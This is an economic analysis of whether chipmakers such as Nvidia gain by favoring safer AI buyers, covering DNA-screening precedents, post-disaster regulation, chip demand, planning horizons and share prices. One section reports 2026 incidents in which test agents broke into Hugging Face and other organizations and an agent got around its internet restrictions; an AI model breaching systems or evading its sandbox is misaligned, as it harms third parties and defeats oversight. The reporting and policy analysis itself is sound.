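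In 2009 five of the companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members check every gene order against a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. They also check who the customer is and whether it has a legitimate use for the DNA. If a sequence looks dangerous, an employee reviews the order and may question the customer or refuse the order.

The motives were probably mixed. Many of the people involved were biologists who took the danger seriously. They also had a commercial reason, similar to the one in the chipmaker argument, because a single outbreak traced to mail-order DNA could bring harsh rules for every company selling it. The US government was already drafting screening guidance, which it issued in 2010 as a voluntary standard, and companies with a working system were better placed to influence it.

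Members have argued about the cost of checking orders from the start. Before the consortium existed, two of its future founders proposed a fully automatic check that would have been faster and cheaper, while a rival group of mostly German companies wanted experts to review doubtful orders. The consortium's protocol included human review. Checks now make up a larger share of the price of an order, because DNA has become much cheaper while experts' time has not. If the average check costs $3, it would have added 0.3% to the price of a 1,000-letter gene in the mid-2000s, when one cost about $1,000. It adds more than 3% today, when one costs less than $100. Members also lose some customers who don't want to answer questions or wait.

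Nonmembers can take those customers. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity, but a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check orders. Screening can also miss disguised orders. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

Since members pay for checks that their competitors can skip, some have supported making screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House tried to make it partly compulsory by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. The Trump administration ordered a rewrite of that policy in May 2025.

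DNA screening survived because companies that screen refuse very few orders and so lose little revenue. They check both the customer and the order, and they can tell from the order whether the DNA is dangerous. An order for 50,000 chips looks the same whether or not the buyer is careful, so a chipmaker could copy only the customer check, which is the less precise of the two.

No outbreak has come from mail-order DNA, but nobody knows whether the screening has prevented one.

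### When the losses lasted

| Case | Rules that followed | Suppliers' sales | How long the loss lasted | Customers screened for safety beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, reactor supplier (Areva) | German phase-out, new standards in Japan | Down 2.6% in 2011, backlog steady | Fuel sales weak for at least a year | Shared code still in draft |
| Fukushima, uranium miners | The same | Japanese demand collapsed | More than six years | None known |
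| Deepwater Horizon, rigs and equipment | Drilling halt, stricter equipment rules | Deep Gulf work stopped, demand elsewhere strong | About one to three years | None known |
| Bhopal, other chemical companies | Emissions reporting, accident prevention rules | No lasting fall | Reputation weak for years | None known |
| Uber crash, Nvidia | Arizona suspended Uber's tests | Car revenue grew | No visible loss | None known |
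| DNA synthesis | Voluntary guidance, before any disaster | No disaster yet | Not applicable | Yes, from 2009 |

Most of the chemical companies in the table are Union Carbide's competitors rather than its suppliers, so they show how blame spreads through an industry but not how it moves up a supply chain.

The table also overrepresents accidents that brought a backlash, because it lists famous ones. People remember Bhopal, Fukushima and Three Mile Island partly because of what governments did afterward. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people, about fifteen times as many as Deepwater Horizon. Britain rewrote its offshore safety rules, and its oil production reached a record in 1999. Few people outside the oil industry mention Piper Alpha when they discuss how disasters affect a technology.

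Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 serious accidents cause suppliers a lasting loss, and that people remember 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Then 8 of the 17 accidents they remember, or 47%, caused a lasting loss. A chipmaker that relied on the accidents people remember would think a lasting loss almost five times as likely as it is. The overestimate is smaller for an AI catastrophe, which by definition is harmful enough to change national politics. Stricter rules would then be quite likely, but they could still come without reducing suppliers' sales, as they did after Piper Alpha.

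A better method is to choose accidents by severity and then look at what followed. Csereklyei does this for three nuclear accidents rated five or higher on the international seven-point scale, including the 1969 partial meltdown of an experimental reactor at Lucens, Switzerland, which hardly anyone cites as a precedent. Csereklyei finds that only the 1986 Chernobyl accident reduced reactor construction worldwide, and that in some regions the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. But an earlier study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which Csereklyei reviews, found that Three Mile Island also had a significant effect. With so few accidents, the answer can depend on the method.

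Suppliers suffered lasting losses where customers could switch to something else. Power companies could replace nuclear electricity with gas, coal or renewables. In the week after Fukushima, shares in German solar companies rose by 52.6% more than the market would explain, according to Ferstl and colleagues. Drivers couldn't stop using oil in 2010, so drilling recovered. Weak demand before the accident made things worse for reactor suppliers in the 1970s, but suppliers can suffer lasting losses even when demand looks strong, since many people expected a nuclear revival just before Fukushima.

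Public fear probably matters too, though Bhopal suggests it isn't enough when customers have no good alternative. The psychologist Paul Slovic found in the 1980s that people saw nuclear power as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. Many people might describe AI the same way after a disaster.

Only a few cases support this pattern, and the suppliers that suffered longest all sold to the nuclear industry. Nuclear power had substitutes, the public feared it, and plants took a decade to build, so these accidents can't show which of the three hurt suppliers most. A chipmaker would also face public fear but not the long construction times, and no earlier accident has hit a supplier in that position.

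## What rules after an AI disaster would do to chip demand

Rules that follow an AI disaster wouldn't all reduce chip sales, and some could raise them. Much depends on whether a rule limits training new models or using finished ones. Many chips can do both, so developers can move them from one job to the other when the rules change.

### Why slower growth hurts chipmakers more than their customers

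A chipmaker earns money only when customers add or replace chips, not from the chips they already have. Suppose the AI industry owns 100 chips, wants 50% more next year, and has to replace the fifth that wear out. It would buy 70 chips, 50 to expand and 20 as replacements. If it stopped expanding, it would buy only 20, so chip sales would fall by 71% even though the industry would still be using 100 chips.

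Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, expected Microsoft, Amazon and Google to stop building data centers and "digest what they have" if AI slowed down. Their profits could keep rising while their spending fell, much as Amazon's cash flow surged when it cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic. Replacement sales would give a chipmaker some protection, but they are a small part of its business while customers are expanding quickly.

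The table applies several rules to the invented industry for one year.

| Rule | Chips bought | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 70 | None |
| Cap that keeps training at its current level | 50 | −29% |
| Pause on all training | 10 | −86% |
| Limits that block 30% of data-center expansion | 55 | −21% |
| Testing and monitoring that need 10% more chips | 85 | +21% |

The results depend heavily on how fast the industry is growing and on the split between training and everyday use, which developers publish little about.

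### A cap or a pause on training

Governments have mostly used computing power to decide which models to examine more closely. Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10²⁶ calculations had become the standard threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. A cap would go further and forbid runs above a set size. Belfield cites a forecast that by 2030 a single run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. Such a run would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. A cap near today's level would remove the reason to buy that many chips for training.

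But a cap on each run wouldn't limit how many runs there are or how many companies do them. The technology analyst Dan Ives argued in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. Catching up would take chips, so a chipmaker might sell less to the leaders and more to those trying to catch up.

A pause on all training would hurt chip sales much more, at least at first. Developers could move their training chips to everyday use, running existing models, and each chip they moved would be one they didn't have to buy. In the example, the industry would need 90 chips for everyday use the next year and would still have 80 working ones, so it would buy only 10. By the following year it would have used up the spare chips and would buy 63, compared with 105 without a pause.

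A pause that applied only to frontier models would reduce chip demand less. If experiments and smaller models still used half of the training chips, the industry would buy 30 in the first year instead of 10. A long pause might also slow the growth of everyday use, since new models attract new customers.

A shortage would protect a chipmaker's sales from a cap, but not much from a pause. If the chipmaker could make only 50 chips when customers wanted 70, it would lose no sales under the cap but would still lose 40 under the full pause.

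### Licenses, liability and insurance

Scharre proposes that governments let only authorized computing providers acquire large numbers of advanced chips, and only licensed AI companies use enough of them to train the most capable models. Belfield expects that if only frontier training needed a license, very few chip buyers would need approval, once or twice a year each, and the license would add little to the cost of a training run. But if the regulator rarely gave approval, the license would work like a pause.

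Requiring a license to own chips in bulk could shut out many more customers. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-center products to the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, according to Tom's Hardware. Sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year. Some of these smaller buyers would probably struggle to get a license. But licensed companies would take on some of their users and need more chips to serve them, so Nvidia would lose only part of those sales.

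Compulsory insurance would probably make little difference to chip demand. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. If a developer had a 2% chance each year of causing a loss that large, a fair premium would be around $400 million a year. Nvidia's data-center customers together spend that much in about eight hours.

Unlimited liability for chip buyers could matter more, because many of them rely on borrowed money and lenders might no longer trust them to repay it. Lenders were already nervous in October 2026, when the interest rate on CoreWeave's bonds rose toward 15%. A law could also make chipmakers liable for what their customers do. That would add a new cost on top of any lost sales and give chipmakers a much more direct reason to check their buyers.

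### Testing and monitoring

Testing an AI model uses chips because the model has to run, often thousands of times. Regulators could also require more tests before allowing a release, as Belfield suggests. Monitoring could use even more chips, because it continues for as long as people use the model. If a second model checked everything the first one wrote, using a tenth as much computing power, everyday use would need 10% more.

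Testing and monitoring rules would raise chip sales only if developers bought extra chips to comply. A developer with a fixed budget might train less instead, and its total demand would stay the same. Long tests could also delay a model's release and the income that would have paid for the next order of chips. Still, chipmakers have the least to fear from these rules, and Huang has promoted monitoring as a use for AI.

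### Limits on data centers

A limit on data-center construction affects both AI training and everyday AI use, because customers can't use chips without a building and a power supply. Builders can often move to another state or country, so one local ban may only delay a sale. Widespread delays can still be expensive for a chipmaker.

This kind of rule became more likely in November 2026 without any AI catastrophe. Democrats won control of Congress on November 3 and did well in states where opposition to data centers had grown. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-center capacity expected to open in 2028, according to *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026). People often object to data centers over electricity bills, water use and noise, so a chipmaker couldn't prevent these limits by choosing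 customers who train AI carefully. A disaster would still give opponents another argument.

### Why regulators may aim at the chips

Regulators often can't tell how dangerous a model is until after training, and a thief can copy a finished model quickly. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that officials can count, and frontier training takes tens of thousands of them in large, visible buildings. Scharre compares chips to the uranium and plutonium that governments control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so after a disaster they could extend rules they know how to enforce.

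Belfield describes how controls on chips might develop. Each chip would first be registered with a unique identity. Inspectors would then track it from owner to owner and make random checks, and later chips might have built-in security features. Under one proposal, inspectors would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. If a chip doesn't respond in time, its owner may be using it for a training run that the government doesn't know about. The inspector learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is working on.

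Tracking alone could help a chipmaker, because governments might allow sales to countries they now distrust if the seller could prove where its chips were. Limits on what a chip can do would be worse for sales, because customers would pay less for a chip that blocked large training jobs or that a government could switch off. But if governments also banned older chips without the new features, sales might rise briefly as customers replaced them.

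Regulating AI by counting chips works only while the most capable models need a lot of them. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many sites, would weaken the approach. Governments might then drop chip controls, or they might apply them to much smaller purchases, which would affect far more of a chipmaker's customers.

### One country's rules and international ones

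If only one country limited training, developers could train elsewhere and keep buying chips. A chipmaker's share of those sales would depend on where the developers went. Nvidia's latest sales forecast assumes no revenue from data-center computing products in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), so Nvidia would gain little if training moved there from the US. A US limit that China ignored could hurt Nvidia more than the chip industry as a whole.

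An international agreement would leave developers with fewer countries where they could avoid regulation. Scharre and Belfield suggest that supplier countries sell advanced chips only to countries that regulate their use. A few governments could enforce this, because making the most advanced chips depends on Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and the US. Chipmakers would lose buyers in countries that refused to regulate AI, but countries that joined might get more reliable access to chips than they have now.

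Belfield expects the institutions needed for such an agreement to take years or decades to build, as they did for nuclear energy. Mint's *US market crash* reports that in September China dismissed concerns about the pace of AI as "fearmongering." A catastrophe might change minds in both countries, but a chipmaker would probably face national rules for several years first.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

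In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during tests.

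Both developers slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a several-week pause in riskier kinds of training. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

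In his September 12 essay, Amodei asked for permanent outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination among the leading developers and more international cooperation, but not for a halt to training, as Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown* points out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk supported him.

President Trump said late in September that the US was not going to put on the brakes, and the voluntary White House accord of September 29 doesn't limit how many chips a developer may buy. No federal law limiting AI training seems to have passed in the following two months, and investors didn't expect one soon. After the November elections, some analysts thought a divided government would make sharp changes in the law less likely.

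### Nvidia's sales kept growing

Nvidia's revenue rose 20%, from $96.2 billion in the quarter ending July 26 to $115.8 billion in the quarter ending October 25. The later quarter included the training pauses, Amodei's essay and the White House accord. Nvidia forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter.

This suggests that short pauses at two large developers don't noticeably reduce chip sales. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a long government-imposed pause on all developers. The two developers stopped only some kinds of training, for weeks at a time, and could use the same chips for other work. Many customers had also ordered their chips months earlier, and a developer that expects to resume training soon has little reason to give up its place in the queue.

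Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers are better evidence of what it expects. They rose sharply during the quarter, mainly because Nvidia agreed to buy memory for several years ahead. Of the $390 billion total, $203 billion falls in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. Nvidia would be unlikely to have committed to so much if it had expected strict rules to cut its sales that year. But it may have underestimated the risk, and these commitments would make a sudden backlash more expensive for it.

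### Share prices and fears of a bubble

Investors responded to Amodei's essay faster than customers did. On September 14, Nvidia's shares closed down 3.3% and AMD's 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

Oil had also risen above $108 a barrel by that day, and traders saw an 89% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). Higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, so chip shares might have fallen anyway. But interest rates and oil prices can't easily explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning while chipmakers fell. Roytburg's explanation is that those three companies pay for the chips and could profit by spending less on them.

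A crude event study can estimate the effect. Nvidia fell by about 3.3% after the essay, even though the essay proposed no halt to training. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell by 0.5%, so Nvidia did 2.8 percentage points worse than the market. For a company worth about $5.2 trillion, that is roughly $145 billion, or almost seven months of profit at the rate of its latest quarter.

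But Nvidia's shares often move that much for other reasons. They fell 3.2% on October 14, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Falls Again as AI Chip Sell-Off Deepens*. They still closed at $221.30, slightly above their price of about $218 before Amodei's essay. If safety fears caused the September loss, investors had stopped worrying or found other reasons for optimism within a month.

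The October fall had little to do with safety. Higher-than-expected US inflation had made another interest rate rise more likely. Investors also worried about a Chinese company's claimed progress in memory chips and, as Hindustan Times' *US chip stocks fall* (2026) reports, about companies borrowing heavily to build data centers. The memory chipmaker SK Hynix lost 23.1% in the five trading days to October 15, while Nvidia lost only 2.9%, according to Cash-Online's *SK Hynix Aktie stürzt ab* (2026). Fear of stricter AI rules would hardly have hit a memory supplier eight times as hard as Nvidia.

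Nvidia's shares fell 3.2% on the day Huang's promise to cut off unsafe developers came out, but the reports don't list the promise as a cause. TSMC announced record profits the next day, and its shares fell too. Investors seemed to doubt that demand would last, fearing that AI is a bubble in which companies spend more than they will ever earn back. The main index of US chip shares fell another 6.7% on October 22 over the same doubts, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026).

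The biggest fall came on November 5, two days after the elections, when Nvidia lost more than 9% and the chip index more than 12%. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months* attributes the losses to fears of tougher AI regulation. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that investors were particularly worried that new Democratic governors would pause data-center construction. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $450 billion, or about 20 months of profit.

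Nvidia's fall that day also had causes other than regulation. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) mentions rising interest rates, worries about debt and a weak forecast from the chip company Qualcomm. The whole market had risen the day before, when investors already knew most of the election results. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on November 5, so Nvidia fell only about 3.5 points more than the market. That comparison probably understates the effect of the political news, because the news also pulled down many other companies in the index.

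Investors apparently thought some rules would reduce chip sales. They reacted most strongly to limits on buildings, which affect every use of AI, and less to a call for slower training. But these prices don't show what investors expect after a catastrophe, because a share price combines the chance of an event with the loss it would cause. If investors saw a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would halve Nvidia's value, that risk would lower its share price by only 0.5%.

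### Why these incidents say little about a catastrophe

The 2026 incidents damaged companies and alarmed experts but caused no mass harm. Governments often respond weakly to near misses and then strongly to a disaster of the same kind, as the US nuclear regulator did after Davis-Besse and then Three Mile Island.

Trump's refusal to slow AI is weak evidence for the same reason. Politicians can safely favor growth while voters see hacking incidents mainly as a problem for technology companies. If an AI system had killed thousands of people, politicians would face the victims' families, hearings, and opponents who could quote their earlier promises.

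Smaller incidents can still affect what happens later, because rushed officials tend to use proposals they already have. The White House accord gives them a list of controls that Congress could make mandatory. Those controls would require more audits without limiting training, so chipmakers should prefer them to a pause drafted in the first weeks after a disaster.

### Governments might protect the industry instead

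Trout considers the possibility that governments would rescue AI developers after a disaster because they see the industry as vital to the economy and national security. Both Republican and Democratic administrations have increasingly treated it that way. A rescue could be a bailout, or cheap loans and government contracts that help the industry recover. The government might also pay for the emergency response and for aid to victims, costs that the developer responsible would otherwise face. But after a quick look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Trout thinks the companies involved got little help of this kind.

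Support for its customers would help a chipmaker almost as much as direct support, because rescued developers could keep paying for chips. Governments might also want more AI after a disaster, for example to defend computer networks against systems like the one that caused it.

A government could stop private companies from training frontier models and take over the work. Belfield describes a joint project between the US, its allies and private companies that would do frontier training in highly secure facilities. The project would need enormous numbers of chips, so a ban on private training wouldn't necessarily reduce sales. But the chipmaker would depend on one powerful customer that could also regulate it.

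Trout thinks a rescue and a regulatory backlash are partly mutually exclusive, so the more someone expects one, the less they should expect the other. But governments sometimes do both. Within two weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US promised airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Two months later, to get people flying again, it passed a law that imposed stricter security rules and put the federal government in charge of airport screening.

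If an AI disaster led to the same combination of stricter safety rules and government help to keep developers in business, chip sales might recover quickly. A chipmaker that expects this has less reason to spend money on preventing a disaster. If it thought a rescue that left its sales intact was as likely as a backlash, its break-even cost would be half what it would be if a backlash were certain.

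## How far ahead chipmakers and their investors plan

In the earlier invented example, a chipmaker could spend 1.2% of its annual profit on favoring safer buyers because it counted ten years of lost profit. The number of years a decision-maker considers is called the planning horizon. Companies rarely publish theirs, but their contracts, investments and pay rules give some idea of how far ahead they look.

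### Nvidia's firm plans cover about two years

Nvidia releases new AI hardware about once a year. Its latest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, about a sixth of the company's revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. At that pace Nvidia finds out quickly whether a product sells, so it has little need to think ten years ahead about any one chip.

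Nvidia has to order parts well before it sells them. The table gives the value, in billions of dollars, of the supplies and manufacturing capacity it had promised to buy. The July figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the October figures come from Tom's Hardware.

| Fiscal year (ends in January) | Promised by July 26, 2026 | Promised by October 25, 2026 |
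|---|---|---|
| 2027, remainder | 92 | 69 |
| 2028 | 87 | 203 |
| 2029 | 88 | 92 |
| 2030 and later | 12 | 26 |
| Total | 279 | 390 |

About 93% of the October total falls due by January 2029, a little over two years later. Nvidia seems to have already promised to buy nearly everything it needs for fiscal 2028. It expects revenue to grow by about 75% that year, to roughly $740 billion, and the goods it sells to cost 27–28% of revenue. That comes to $200–208 billion, in line with the $203 billion it has promised to spend. Some of those parts may go into chips it sells later, so the match may be partly coincidence. For fiscal 2029 it has promised less than half as much.

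These promises would make an early backlash more expensive than in the invented example. If new rules cut Nvidia's fiscal 2028 sales by 40%, it could be stuck with about $80 billion of unneeded parts, unless it could cancel, postpone or resell them. Memory might be the easiest part to resell because, according to CIO Dive, Nvidia expects the memory shortage to last through that fiscal year. But rules that hit the whole AI industry could also end the shortage.

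Nvidia's longest-range plans involve leasing data centers and guaranteeing other companies' leases. As of July, it had committed $25 billion to data centers it plans to lease for its own use, with $20 billion of that due in fiscal 2032 or later. It is also guaranteeing an OpenAI affiliate's lease payments on a campus in Ohio. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its hardware there could bring in $150–200 billion, and it expects several upgrades over the 20-year leases. A rule that blocked those upgrades in the 2030s would cost Nvidia sales it already hopes to make.

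### Plants and machines outlast chip designs

A foundry has to plan further ahead than a chip designer. TSMC takes two to three years to build and equip a new chip plant, then spreads the cost of most of the equipment over about five years in its accounts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant costs 100 today, opens in three years and then earns 25 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the owner recovers its money about 11 years from now. If new rules cut the plant's earnings by 40% from the day it opened, recovering the money would take about 26 years, and the equipment might wear out first. A designer that buys parts and sells the finished chips within a year has much less money tied up when the rules change.

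ASML's most advanced machines cost $200 million or more each. ASML gets most of its money by the time it delivers a machine, so a customer such as TSMC has to earn back the price. But ASML's sales depend on whether its customers keep expanding. If a foundry has 100 machines, wants 10% more and replaces two old ones, it buys 12. If it stops expanding, it buys two, and ASML's machine sales to it fall by 83%. The same thing happens to chip sales when data centers stop growing, but lithography machines last longer than chips, so ASML has fewer replacement sales. It would still service the machines already in use. Service and upgrades brought in about €6.5 billion of its €28.3 billion in sales in 2024.

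The companies with the longest-lived assets probably have a strong interest in avoiding a backlash, but two things weaken that interest. First, their plants and machines aren't only for AI. TSMC could use some of its capacity for phone processors if AI orders collapsed, although it would probably earn less. Second, long contracts, such as Nvidia's deals with memory makers, move some of the risk to the customer, and Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, has indicated that Nvidia could pay suppliers in advance to help them expand. A memory maker with such a contract is protected from a fall in demand until the contract ends, but its new plant will outlast the contract.

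These companies also know the least about AI developers. TSMC warned in its April 2025 annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits" what it can find out about who uses its chips and how. It was worried about export controls, because chips it had made for one customer had turned up in the Chinese company Huawei's products. If TSMC can't always tell which company ends up with a chip, it can hardly tell whether that company tests its AI models properly. It could ask Nvidia to check, but that would mean making demands of one of its largest customers.

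### Huang's shares matter more than his pay

Nvidia pays its senior executives partly in shares, and the number they get depends on the company's results. According to Nvidia's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), one share award depends on a single year's operating income, and executives receive the shares over four years. The other depends on how Nvidia's return to shareholders over three years compares with that of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Executives also get a cash bonus based on one year's revenue. Because none of these measures covers more than three years, a backlash in the fourth year would cost executives money only through shares they still held.

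Very few executives stand to gain or lose as much as Huang from what their company earns ten years from now. His Nvidia shares are worth far more than his pay. On December 2, 2026, he owned 811 million of them, worth about $123.1 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Jensen Huang holds $52.5 million less in Nvidia stock*. Gupta reports in *Jensen Huang to forfeit $108 million in unvested Nvidia shares after exit* that when Huang resigned in November, he stood to lose awards worth about $108 million, or 0.07% of his wealth. Nearly 97% of that wealth was in Nvidia shares. Huang cofounded the company in 1993 and has been a director for all but eleven days since. He last gave notice of a planned share sale in October 2025.

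The invented example can be used to estimate roughly how much money Huang might lose in a catastrophe. Nvidia's market value on December 2 was about 14 times its annual profit, at the rate of its latest quarter. At that ratio, a company that earned 100 a year would be worth 1,400, so a backlash that destroyed 246 of value would lower its share price by about 18%. The same fall in Nvidia's share price would lose Huang about $22 billion. Lowering the yearly probability of a catastrophe by half a percentage point would then be worth about $110 million a year to him.

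That is a lot of money, but Huang could easily overlook it. Between September 18 and December 2, Nvidia's share price fell by 28% and his stake lost about $49 billion, though there was no AI catastrophe. An executive who lives through swings like that may not pay much attention to a small change in an unlikely risk.

Huang also can't decide alone how far ahead Nvidia plans. He owns less than 4% of the company, and his shares carry no extra votes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*). He resigned on November 12 for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The board unanimously reinstated him on November 23, days after its chair said it did not intend to (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). If Huang had been quietly favoring careful developers, a successor could have dropped the policy without anyone outside the company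 noticing.

Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, it set up a committee of independent directors on national security and export controls, and that the company was recruiting a chief compliance officer. Government investigations were already under way, so the board was responding to a threat that could hurt Nvidia within months.

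### Whether managers give up long-run value

The best-known evidence that managers are shortsighted comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 2005), which surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55% would delay a new project to meet one, even if that meant a small loss of value. To make earnings smoother, 78% would give up some value, but most of them would accept only a small loss, and 2% of all the executives would accept a large one. Many thought investors would punish a missed target so harshly that missing it would do more harm than the sacrifices needed to meet it.

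Survey answers don't show how much value companies lose this way. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), the economist Steven Kaplan notes that critics have made this complaint since around 1980. He argues that if they had been right, decades of neglected investment should have hurt corporate profits, but profits were close to record highs. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), by Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, found that companies slow the growth of research and other investment when more of the chief executive's shares are about to vest (become available to sell). These findings could both be true if the cuts are real but modest.

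Nvidia is under less of this pressure than most companies as long as AI is booming. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, executives began to earn the one-year share awards once operating income passed $46.0 billion. Nvidia's operating income that year was $130.4 billion, though the awards use a slightly different measure. For the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, and took in $115.8 billion. If it had turned away buyers worth 5% of that revenue and sold the chips to nobody else, it would still have taken in about $110 billion, which is above the middle of its forecast, though analysts might have been disappointed.

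The pressure would grow if sales slowed. Executives would be closer to missing their targets, and favoring safer buyers would cost more because chips would no longer be scarce.

### A share price already counts distant profits

A share is worth what investors think the company will earn over its whole life. Even an investor with a short horizon, who plans to sell next month, therefore has to care about profits ten years away, because the sale price will depend on what the next buyer expects those profits to be.

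Nvidia's share price mostly reflects profits that investors expect after 2029. At the rate of its latest quarter, the company earns about $260 billion a year. Three years of that profit, discounted at 10%, are worth about $650 billion, less than a fifth of its market value of roughly $3.7 trillion in early December. If annual profit jumped to $400 billion and stayed there, three years of it would still be worth only about a quarter of that market value. A backlash could take away many of the later profits, so an executive who wanted a high share price today would have a reason to prevent one.

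Favoring safer buyers would raise a chipmaker's share price only if investors noticed the benefit, which may be too small to notice. In the invented example, favoring safer buyers for a year is worth 1.23 to a company valued at 1,400. If investors understood the policy perfectly and it cost nothing, the share price would rise by 0.09%, or about 13 cents on a share that closed at $151.72. Nvidia's price often moves 30 times that much in a day.

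Investors also can't see which customers a chipmaker serves first. Jeremy Stein (1989) shows in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* how such gaps in investors' information can make managers shortsighted even when investors value the future correctly. Investors use current earnings to predict later ones, so a manager can raise the share price by boosting earnings now at the company's later expense. Investors expect this and allow for it, so if a manager refuses to do it, the company looks weaker than it is. Likewise, a sale that a chipmaker turned down for safety reasons would look like weak demand unless the chipmaker explained why, which would mean publicly calling a customer unsafe.

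Shareholders could directly ask a chipmaker to favor safer buyers. In the fall of 2025, Nvidia contacted investors holding 34% of its shares about governance, pay and sustainability. The ballot for its June 2026 meeting had four shareholder proposals, on voting rules, faith-based employee groups, civil liberties at work and greenhouse gas emissions, and none on the safety of customers' AI. This is weak evidence that shareholders are indifferent to the issue, because US companies can often exclude proposals about ordinary business decisions, such as whom to sell to, from the ballot.

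### Risk warnings protect companies in court

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to tell investors what could go wrong. The warnings at the end of Nvidia's August 2026 results list competition, defects, reliance on outside manufacturers and, last, changes in laws and regulations. They don't mention an AI accident or misuse by a customer.

In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia warned that problems with the responsible use of its technology, including AI, could damage its reputation and finances and expose it to legal claims. It also warned that AI laws could raise its costs or keep some products out of some countries. The OECD's *Nvidia Expands Support for Chinese AI Models Amid U.S. Regulatory Risks*, an AI-generated summary, says Nvidia also names possible US rules on Chinese AI models as a risk. So Nvidia has told investors about a version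 of the danger that might lead chipmakers to favor safer buyers.

But these warnings are weak evidence of what worries Nvidia's managers. A 1995 US law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings. Lawyers therefore have much more reason to add risks than to remove them. A warning also doesn't oblige the company to do anything. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (John Campbell and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing more risk write more about it. The warnings are therefore somewhat informative, but a company's spending is much better evidence of what worries its managers.

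### The break-even cost with a shorter horizon

The table shows how the invented example, in which the loss is 40 a year for ten years, changes if a manager ignores everything after a certain year.

| Years of loss counted | Value of the loss today | Break-even cost (% of annual profit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 69 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 99 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 152 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 246 | 1.2 |

A manager who counts only the next three years, the longest period in Nvidia's share awards, would spend 0.5% of annual profit instead of 1.2%. A manager who counts all ten years but discounts the future at about 39% a year would spend the same. At Nvidia's current profit, 0.5% is still about $1.3 billion a year.

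A short horizon reduces spending much more if regulation is delayed. Suppose the rules take two years to arrive after the catastrophe. A manager who looks ten years ahead would count eight years of losses and still spend about 0.9%. One who looks three years ahead would count one year of losses and spend only 0.15%. If the catastrophe were more than three years away, the second manager would ignore it, even though chips delivered today might help cause it.

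A manager's estimate of the risk can matter far more than the planning horizon. Suppose favoring safer buyers removes a quarter of the risk, as in the example, but the manager thinks the chance of a catastrophe is only 1 in 10,000 each year. Counting all ten years of losses, the break-even cost for a company with Nvidia's profit would be about $16 million a year, enough to pay for a small team but not to justify turning away a large order. Counting the losses forever would raise it only to about $26 million. If the manager put the annual chance at one in a million, the ten-year figure would be about $160,000, and a manager who put it at zero would spend nothing regardless of the horizon.

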